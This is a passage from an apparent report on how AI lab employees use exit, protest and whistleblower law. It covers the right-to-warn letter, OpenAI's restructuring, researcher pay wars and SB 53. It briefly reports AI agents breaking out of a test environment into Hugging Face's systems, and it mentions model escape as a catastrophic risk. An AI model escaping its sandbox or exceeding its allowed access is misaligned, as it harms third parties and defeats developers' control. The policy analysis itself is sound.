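| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

The letter lists eleven current and former OpenAI employees, as TIME reported, though The New York Times described a group that included nine. Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed as former OpenAI employees, and Ramana Kumar signed as a former DeepMind employee. Neel Nanda, a DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only person to sign by name while still employed at one of the companies. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

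Four current OpenAI employees signed the right-to-warn letter, which asked executives to tolerate criticism, and all four did so anonymously. Six months earlier, 747 employees had signed a letter that most senior executives supported and that protected the value of the employees' shares. These numbers somewhat exaggerate the difference in willingness to sign, since the organisers of the right-to-warn letter may not have approached many people. But the anonymous signatories feared retaliation, and they knew of a recent dismissal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, says that OpenAI fired him after he sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information, which he says was not sensitive.

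Critics noticed that few specific accusations accompanied the letter. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one in The New York Times report. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India, which some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this at the time. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements still prevented the signatories from saying more. That is plausible, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether the signatories have serious allegations they cannot disclose or none at all.

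OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that "rigorous debate" was crucial and that employees could already use an anonymous integrity hotline, but it did not endorse the four principles. A company-run hotline does not meet the second principle, which also called for a route to regulators and an independent organisation.

Companies have adopted the principles only in part. OpenAI had met part of the first principle before the letter appeared, by giving up the non-disparagement clause and the threat to vested equity. In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. The policy also gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of it, which covers a small part of the second principle. No frontier AI company is known to have accepted the fourth.

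The letter therefore had little direct effect on the companies. It probably mattered more for describing the problem to legislators, who can require every company to do what one might refuse to do alone.

### Former staff and the restructuring

OpenAI planned to free its commercial arm from the control of its nonprofit, which would keep a stake in the business. Musk was already suing to stop the change when, on 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court to hear their views. They included Rosie Campbell, who had signed the letter for Altman's return. The group argued that OpenAI's mission depended on the nonprofit's control and that giving up that control would "fundamentally violate" the mission, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*.

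In a declaration of his own, Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov had also come to believe that OpenAI's charter, which commits it to safety and to benefiting everyone, had served to "attract and retain idealistic talent" without restraining the company. If he was right, the charter gave management a form of the loyalty that Hirschman described.

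Markov worked for Anthropic, which would benefit if OpenAI's plans failed. But he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose money if Musk won. Such equity had given employees a reason to support management in November 2023, and Markov spoke out even though it gave him a reason to keep quiet.

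The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief, so the former employees had no effect in court. She wrote that the brief made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

They had more success with state officials. On 23 April more than 30 people published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Nine were former OpenAI employees, five of whom had also joined the court brief, so sixteen former employees joined one or both efforts. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, explains that OpenAI needed both officials' approval for the plan and had to complete it by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion investment. Either attorney general could therefore veto the plan, and a delay past the deadline would cost OpenAI part of the investment.

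On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding talks with the two attorneys general. After the restructuring that October, the company still had what OpenAI calls a "controlling non-profit".

The announcement came 12 days after the former employees' letter, but the letter alone is unlikely to have changed the plan. Musk's lawsuit was already under way, and a coalition of Californian charities, foundations and labour groups had asked for an investigation two weeks before the letter. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit because only they had the power to say no. Former employees could contribute first-hand knowledge, which other critics lacked, of how OpenAI had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit and reassure its staff. It is unknown whether that knowledge influenced the attorneys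 general.

The campaign continued after the announcement. In June two watchdog groups published The OpenAI Files, a collection of legal documents, press reports and insider accounts. According to Nolan (2025), it questioned the company's leadership and commitment to safety. The nonprofit has since kept formal control, but its board overlaps so heavily with the company's that largely the same people supervise and run the business.

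### Resigning or staying

The strongest reason to resign is that it makes a warning more believable. An employee who praises OpenAI's safety work has a salary to protect, and one who criticises it may be trying to win resources for a team. Kokotajlo risked $1.7 million with nothing obvious to gain, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He estimated a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, well above most published estimates.

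Resigning also removes some limits on what a person can say. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its own and the world's readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024 without any public quarrel. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and he thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready. OpenAI then broke up his team. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, called the race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble" when he announced his own departure (Nolan, 2025).

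Confidentiality obligations still limit what employees can say after they resign. They can give opinions about the company's culture but can't share the test results that might prove their point, and what they know soon goes out of date. Employees who stay see each new model before the public does and can object while there is still time to change it.

Employees who stay can influence a company only if someone there listens to them. Kokotajlo told Goldman that researchers who wanted to publish on the risks of human-level AI faced a "chilling effect" as the company's communications and lobbying staff gained influence over what could be published. He also thought that incentives shaped employees' beliefs. A company in a race will tend to conclude that humanity is better off if it wins, and its employees hear that conclusion every day.

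In *Openness on OpenAI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked with the company's safety researchers, described the people he had met there as earnest and serious about their mission, but thought it fair to ask whether good intentions could survive bad incentives. An employee who stays in good faith to influence the company may find after a few years that the company has influenced them more than they have influenced it.

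The argument about votes inside the company is weaker than it appears, because even before the departures the roughly 30 people working on long-term risks were only about 4% of OpenAI's staff, too few to sway a letter like the one of November 2023. They mattered for their expertise and their access to executives, so losing Sutskever did more damage than losing several junior researchers. Those who remained could still do useful work, and Kokotajlo said that some had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. The four anonymous signatories of the right-to-warn letter also showed that people still at OpenAI shared the concern, which no former employee could have done.

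For most employees, whether to resign probably depends on whether they have already tried to change things from within. Leike had asked for computing power, and Kokotajlo had made his case to Altman. By the time they resigned, they had little influence left to lose. An employee whose managers still change plans in response to objections gives up much more by leaving.

The timing of a departure also matters. Leike's and Sutskever's resignations encouraged other former employees to speak out, so exit prompted voice, as it had in East Germany. But the researchers left separately, and once each had gone, OpenAI had no reason to offer that person anything. If all 30 had threatened to resign together in early 2024 unless the Superalignment team received its promised computing power, executives would have had to choose between honouring a public commitment and explaining why every researcher working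 on long-term safety had left at once.

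## The bidding for AI researchers, 2025–2026

In 2019 Demis Hassabis advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and said they "individually have a lot of power", as Belfield quotes him. The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 had little power, because the company hardly needed them to ship its next product. The people who train the most capable models are a better test of his claim. In 2025 companies began offering some of them far more than the $15 million Google had expected from its first Maven contract.

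### Meta's offers and the replies

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spent the summer of 2025 recruiting for a new superintelligence lab and often approached researchers himself. In June, Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, accused him of dishonesty, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Bosworth told employees some new hires had been offered $100 million in total compensation, but no signing bonus of that size. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who moved from OpenAI's Zurich office to Meta, called the story of their $100 million bonuses "fake news".

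There is better evidence for the larger multi-year packages. WIRED's sources, summarised in OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, described offers from Meta of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. They said Meta had made at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff and that one senior researcher had turned down the job of chief scientist.

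Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites newspaper reports of two Meta pay offers. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, reportedly agreed to $250 million over four years. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines, a package that might have reached $1.5 billion if he stayed at least six years. Meta called that account "inaccurate and ridiculous". Much of the pay was in Meta stock, so its value depended on the share price.

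Bosworth said that Altman was countering Meta's offers, and in August 2025 OpenAI announced special awards for about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its staff. According to TechBriefly (2025), top researchers could receive several million dollars and engineers would average hundreds of thousands, in quarterly payments over two years. Spreading out the payments discourages employees from leaving. A researcher promised $4 million would get $500,000 a quarter, and would give up $2 million by resigning after a year if the later payments depended on staying.

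Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers. He said doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop.

Pay has kept rising. Fore (2026) reports in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* that OpenAI's stock compensation averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Across about 4,000 people, that is $6 billion, or 46% of the company's revenue. The nearest comparison was Google before its stock-market listing, at about a sixth of OpenAI's average after inflation.

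Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and 1.1 billion other share awards, worth more than $270 billion at the first day's close, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. That averages about $51 million for each of 5,300 employees, but the earliest hires hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees passed $100 million, while Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the number at 400 or more.

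These sums clearly show that researchers are scarce, but they are much weaker evidence that researchers can steer a company. Hirschman observed that managers can learn from a departure that something is wrong, but not what it is, and in 2025 most managers assumed the problem was pay.

### Who gained and lost researchers

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used public LinkedIn profiles to measure how many of an AI company's recruits were still there two years after joining. It also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Those figures cover 2023 and 2024, before Meta's campaign.

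*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) gives more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British company. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, excluding managers and non-technical staff.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
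|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | not given |

The ratio of hires to departures partly measures growth. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them in a year. If one lab hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their staff were equally likely to leave.

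As a rough correction, if a lab's staff grows by a proportion *g* in a year and it makes *R* hires per departure, then departures equal *g / (R − 1)* of its starting staff. This gives annual departure rates of about 7% for Anthropic and 21% for OpenAI. The inputs cover different periods, and many employees at a fast-growing lab have had little time to leave, so only the direction of the difference is reasonably reliable. Anthropic does seem to keep its researchers better than OpenAI does.

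SignalFire's ratios of eight and eleven to one have a similar weakness. OpenAI and DeepMind were larger than Anthropic, so they had more people who could move, and it is unclear whether SignalFire adjusted for this.

Data conflict on whether Meta hired more people than it lost during its recruitment drive, the most expensive in the industry. Zeki counted three hires for every departure in 2025. The People in AI dataset shows Meta hiring 778 research scientists in a year and losing 785, a net loss of seven, according to 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*. The two datasets may cover different months, and Zeki also counts engineers.

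The most publicised moves involve few people. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that roughly 50 researchers and engineers went from OpenAI to Anthropic and Meta in the year to August 2026. That is little more than 1% of OpenAI's staff, though losing one leading researcher can hurt a company more than losing dozens of other employees.

### Does a reputation for safety attract people?

If researchers chose employers by safety record, companies would have a commercial reason to improve theirs. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded company and has the best retention, so it is the natural place to look for this effect.

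Some people clearly did choose Anthropic for such reasons. Leike joined within weeks of criticising OpenAI. Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics hardware work and resigned over its agreement with the Pentagon, joined in August 2026. Both had stated their objections before they moved, so their motives are easier to believe than those of someone who explains a lucrative move afterwards.

For the wider workforce, the evidence points mostly to motives other than safety. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's appeal to autonomy, flexible working and popular products, without mentioning safety. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race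 and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public.

The investor Deedy Das claimed that several researchers had turned down Zuckerberg for jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, June 2025). This suggests that they cared about more than money, though Das's firm, Menlo Ventures, had invested in Anthropic. Some of them chose OpenAI a year after it disbanded its main long-term safety team, so safety may not have been their reason. According to Axios, top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

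Amodei's refusal to match Meta's offers is a weaker test than it seems of whether staff would stay for less money, because staying turned out not to mean less money. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the stock market valued it at $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Before dilution from new share issues, an employee who kept $15 million of shares throughout would have had about $310 million, roughly as much as Meta's largest widely reported four-year packages. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, but an employee who expected Anthropic to grow had a financial reason to stay as well as a principled one.

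Amodei has reportedly worried that new recruits are coming for the money. The median Anthropic researcher has been there only 0.8 years, according to the People in AI figures, so about half joined when the company was already extremely valuable. A reputation for safety probably draws safety specialists and drew many of the earliest staff, but there is little sign that it determines where most engineers work. None of these datasets records why people moved.

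### Contracts, shares and borders

California law has voided most non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor, since the nineteenth century, so an AI researcher there can usually resign and join a rival immediately. Trade-secret law still applies. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from prospective hires.

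British courts will enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind had used them for some London staff. They lasted six months for some developers and a year for some senior researchers, who were paid in the meantime. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had become a Microsoft executive, said that DeepMind employees regularly asked him how to escape their notice periods and non-competes, and he urged others not to sign such contracts.

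Such a clause stops researchers from taking their work to a rival, though they can still withhold it from DeepMind. A year away is a long time in a field that changes every few months, so a London researcher's threat to leave is less believable than a Californian's. Even so, 13 of the 29 researchers credited on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have now left the company.

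Unvested equity deters employees from quitting in protest more than it deters them from joining a rival that wants them. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for shares forfeited at the old employer, and WIRED's sources said that the first year's stock vested immediately. Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 had worked similarly. A researcher who leaves to do similar work elsewhere may therefore lose nothing, while someone who quits to criticise the industry gets no such compensation. A few people accept the loss, as Jacob Coxon did when he forfeited equity in 2026.

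Even vested shares can tie employees to a private company, because they can usually sell them only when the company arranges a sale. A stock-market listing loosens that tie. Employees normally have to wait some months after a listing before selling, but Anthropic's were allowed to sell some of their shares immediately, under a rule that Märkische Oderzeitung's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026) calls rare. OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but by October observers expected it to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

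An employee with $10 million in shares that she can sell and $2 million still unvested can now afford to resign over a principle. She can also afford to retire, move to a start-up or stop arguing with her manager. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether staff would leave in large numbers. The shares have traded for only two weeks, which is too short a time to tell.

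Anthropic has also given its staff limited voting rights. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, creates a class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on certain matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake, chooses a majority of the directors and is meant to protect the company's public mission.

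According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the company's trust if they vote together. Like OpenAI's staff in 2023, the employees have the most power when they side with the company's leaders against the body that supervises those leaders. The voting right therefore does little to make employees an independent check on executives.

In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had to hand in their passports. Within China, however, researchers often move between companies. A headhunter quoted in Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* estimates that only about 200 people in the country can lead the training of a large model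 from scratch, and companies bid fiercely for them. These researchers can choose among Chinese employers, but if they object to what all of those employers are doing, they can't easily take their skills abroad.

### Punishment, lost critics and new rivals

An employee's departure can punish the company, remove one of its critics or create a competitor. All three have happened since 2020, but the evidence is strongest for departures creating competitors.

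DeepMind has suffered the clearest losses. In June 2026 it lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within about a day. In August Google's long-serving chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three colleagues to found a start-up. The same afternoon, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. In 2022–23 DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49%, but by 2025–26 it was down to 18.6%.

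Yet DeepMind does not appear to have changed any policy to win these people back. In 2025 it had made publication harder, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. Zeki's researchers think this drove people away, but there is no report that DeepMind relented. The people who left also had conflicting complaints. Some were unhappy that Google was behind in the race, while others disliked how much of the lab's open-ended research had given way to it. Managers could hardly satisfy both groups, and the easiest response was to offer more money.

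Attrition has probably made DeepMind treat its staff more carefully. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is so worried about attrition that it has had no layoffs for years. This benefits employees but does not constrain the technology they build.

The loss of critics is harder to measure, because nobody knows what they would have achieved by staying. DeepMind's recent history fits Hirschman's account of the parents who leave a declining school. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". As those people leave, fewer of the remaining staff will remember DeepMind as a research lab. Sofia Liguori had supported the union drive there before she resigned, so the organisers lost a colleague, although they gained a public witness.

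New companies are the most visible result of employees leaving AI companies, and one of them, Anthropic, has had larger consequences than any letter or walkout by AI staff. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. By May 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). At the end of its first day on the stock market, it was worth about 50% more than OpenAI's last reported valuation of $852 billion.

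It is unclear whether those consequences constrained AI development. Anthropic gave later dissenters somewhere to work, and in September 2023 it published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and DeepMind issued comparable frameworks within eight months. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic's was not the only influence, but a rival's example may have moved OpenAI further than 15 researchers could have from inside the company.

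Anthropic became another competitor in the race that worried many of its founders. Mowshowitz interprets its filing to mean that its core business plan depends on using AI to develop better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He adds that the company will not slow down on its own. People who left OpenAI partly over how it handled a dangerous technology now face much the same pressure to build that technology quickly.

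Later start-ups have struggled even to keep their founders. Sutskever established Safe Superintelligence in 2024, promising that the company would build a safe superintelligent system before anything else. Meta tried and failed to buy the company, then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Murati's Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, lost four co-founders within a year. One of them, Lilian Weng, said that the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors.

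Exit therefore does badly on the test of substitution, because researchers who change companies usually continue similar work. Wallstreetcn describes the same process in China, where researchers take "recipes" for training models with them and competitors quickly catch up. For example, Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024 helped ByteDance advance rapidly in models that handle images and video. Such moves hurt the company that loses researchers, but may well speed up the industry as a whole.

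Hassabis was right that scarce researchers have a lot of power. They have used it to raise their pay, choose their projects and start companies, and a few to avoid work they thought was wrong. Their choices would steer the industry only if many of them refused the same thing at every company that might hire them, and if their employers knew what they were refusing.

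## Legal protection for AI whistleblowers, 2024–2026

Signatories of the 2024 right-to-warn letter wanted companies to tolerate warnings about dangers even when no law had been broken. Lawmakers in California, New York, the European Union and the US Congress have since considered protecting such warnings, but their approaches differ so much that an employee's protection now depends on where she works, whom she tells and what danger she reports.

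### Dangers that break no law

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, tests new models for a frontier AI company in San Francisco. She finds that the latest model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Executives plan to release it with a filter that Ruth bypassed in an afternoon. No law forbids the release, and Ruth wants to warn the government.

Until 2026, California's general whistleblower statute would not have helped an employee who reported a danger but no lawbreaking, because it covers only reports of what an employee reasonably believes to be illegal, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that federal law lets government employees report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken the law.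 Private-sector employees generally have federal protection only for reporting particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as corporate fraud.

The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on organising, does not fill the gap, because it protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Ruth is acting alone, and she is worried about what the model might do to strangers. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians for handing out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes, because the leaflets did not mention the technicians' own labour dispute. In 1978 it accepted that the Act also protects employees who campaign together on some political questions, such as the minimum wage, but warned that the connection to their interests as employees could become too weak for the Act to apply.

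Employees who jointly complain that rushed testing means 80-hour weeks would therefore have a much stronger claim to protection than employees who complain that the model is dangerous. Protests against a customer fall somewhere in between, and Google's 2022 settlement with its dismissed engineers left unresolved whether such protests are protected.

### Staff support for SB 1047

In September 2024, about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most powerful AI models and protected employees who spoke up about the models' risks. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they warned of "expanded access to biological weapons" and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The signatories thought companies could feasibly test for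 such dangers and guard against them. OpenAI whistleblowers had made a similar case to Governor Gavin Newsom the month before in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024).

OpenAI opposed the bill because it expected the rules to slow innovation, so signatories who still worked there were publicly contradicting their employer. Other signatories risked less. Jan Leike had already left OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Rob Keele was the head of legal at xAI, but Elon Musk, who controlled the company, had endorsed the bill.

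Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The employees had shown some independence but had no effect on his decision. Their opponents included the US Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who probably mattered more to a Democratic governor than 120 engineers.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on a report by experts he had convened. The law requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and protects whistleblowers. The staff statement may have helped keep attention on the issue, but there is no direct evidence that it shaped the law's text.

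### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws, Ruth can report a danger that breaks no other law if she meets four conditions:

1. Her employer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.
2. She is a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".
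3. She has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk".
4. She tells the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

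Ruth probably qualifies, because testing for such dangers is her job and a virus could easily kill more than 50 people. If she had found that the model could help a criminal gang shut down hospitals, she might not qualify, because people would be directing the attack. The Institute for Law & AI also notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, and that employees can rarely calculate the harm from a new technology so precisely.

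In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This autonomous cyberattack caused no known deaths, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. If an OpenAI employee had warned of such an attack beforehand, SB 53 would clearly have protected the warning only if the employee had reasonable grounds to expect something far worse, or believed that the company was breaking the law.

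California's SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If a company promised in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without strong safeguards, releasing one without them would be illegal, and any employee could report it under California's general whistleblower statute. Employees could also report materially false statements by the company about catastrophic risk, which are illegal too. Employees can therefore help enforce promises that used to be voluntary, though companies also have a reason to promise less.

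California's SB 53 does not protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. It is also unclear which employees are "covered". Depending on how broadly the term is read, it might include everyone who works on information security or only part of a safety team. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with a federal agency, which could matter for military work.

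If the company fires Ruth, she can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Employers nearly always give another reason, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. OpenAI gave one in January 2026 when it dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence.

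California can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, an amount that a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. Most other breaches of SB 53 by such a company carry penalties of up to $1 million. The threat of a lawsuit by Ruth is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine for retaliation.

### New York's older law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As introduced, it would have protected employees and contractors who reported AI risks, but legislators removed that section before passing the bill in June 2025. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said that state labour law already covered most or all of the same conduct, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

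The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Members of the public can also report incidents. But the act gives individuals no right to sue over violations, and the office it creates has no special channel for employees.

Bores had a good argument. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces a statute that protects anyone who reports a practice they reasonably believe "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The practice need not be illegal or threaten a minimum number of deaths. The statute covers contractors and former employees, and it lets people report to regulators and to any member of Congress or a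 state legislature.

If Ruth moved to her company's New York office, she would have broader protection than in San Francisco. She would normally have to tell a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. She could skip this step if the danger was imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believed that her supervisor already knew and would do nothing. A court could reinstate her, compensate her for lost pay and award punitive damages if the company had acted wilfully or maliciously.

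New York also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" the dangerous practice, while California's general statute protects a refusal only if the work would break the law. If a group of New York engineers declined to help release Ruth's model, each might therefore have a legal defence. This makes the New York clause more useful for collective action than anything in SB 53. However, the engineers would have to show a specific danger to public health or safety, and a general objection to military contracts would probably not be enough. The clause's reach is also limited because most of the leading AI companies are based in California.

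### Europe's rules

The European Union, by contrast, has made more of the dangers illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models against theft. If Ruth worked in Paris on a French contract, a plan to release her model behind a weak filter might well breach that duty. She could then report it under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

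Koivula and Koch explain in their guide that the directive covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation, which SB 53 does not. That protection could matter in AI, where many couples work in the same industry. Ruth would need only reasonable grounds for believing her report was true, and her employer would have to prove that any action against her was unrelated to it.

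It is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model it has not released. Member states have put the directive into national law unevenly, and a 2024 European Commission report found that several needed to improve their protection against retaliation.

The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has run its own reporting channel since November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people professionally connected to a developer can anonymously send documents and answer questions. For the channel's first eight months, the AI Act gave its users no specific protection. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that the Commission acknowledged this gap and stressed the tool's encryption.

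Ruth could use the channel from San Francisco, but the directive wouldn't cover her because her contract is American. A European regulator is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority, so SB 53 wouldn't clearly protect her either, and her safety would depend on staying anonymous.

### The bill in Congress

A federal law could give Ruth similar rights in every state. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. The bill would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025).

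Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee could take their findings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. If their employer retaliated, they would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. They could get their job back with double back pay. According to congress.wiki's page on the act, no contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not remove them.

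Much of the bill's value to AI employees could depend on whether double back pay covers stock as well as salary. Suppose Ruth receives $300,000 a year in salary and $1.5 million in stock, the average stock award at OpenAI in 2025, and is out of work for a year. If back pay means salary alone, doubling it gives her $600,000, a third of the $1.8 million she has lost. If a court includes the stock, she receives $3.6 million.

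Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far. They argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may report a "substantial and specific" danger, so the employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have had a better case under the bill than under SB 53. One of them, Karl Koch, runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the guide to the EU directive. He is an advocate, but the two legal standards clearly differ in their wording.

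The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that whistleblower protections still deserved attention, but did not include those protections in their list of minimum requirements for a federal AI law. Neither the bill nor the amendment is known to have become law by early December.

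Congress could also leave employees with less protection than they have now. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. If the bill overrode SB 53's whistleblower rules without replacing them, Ruth would have only the protection she had in 2025.

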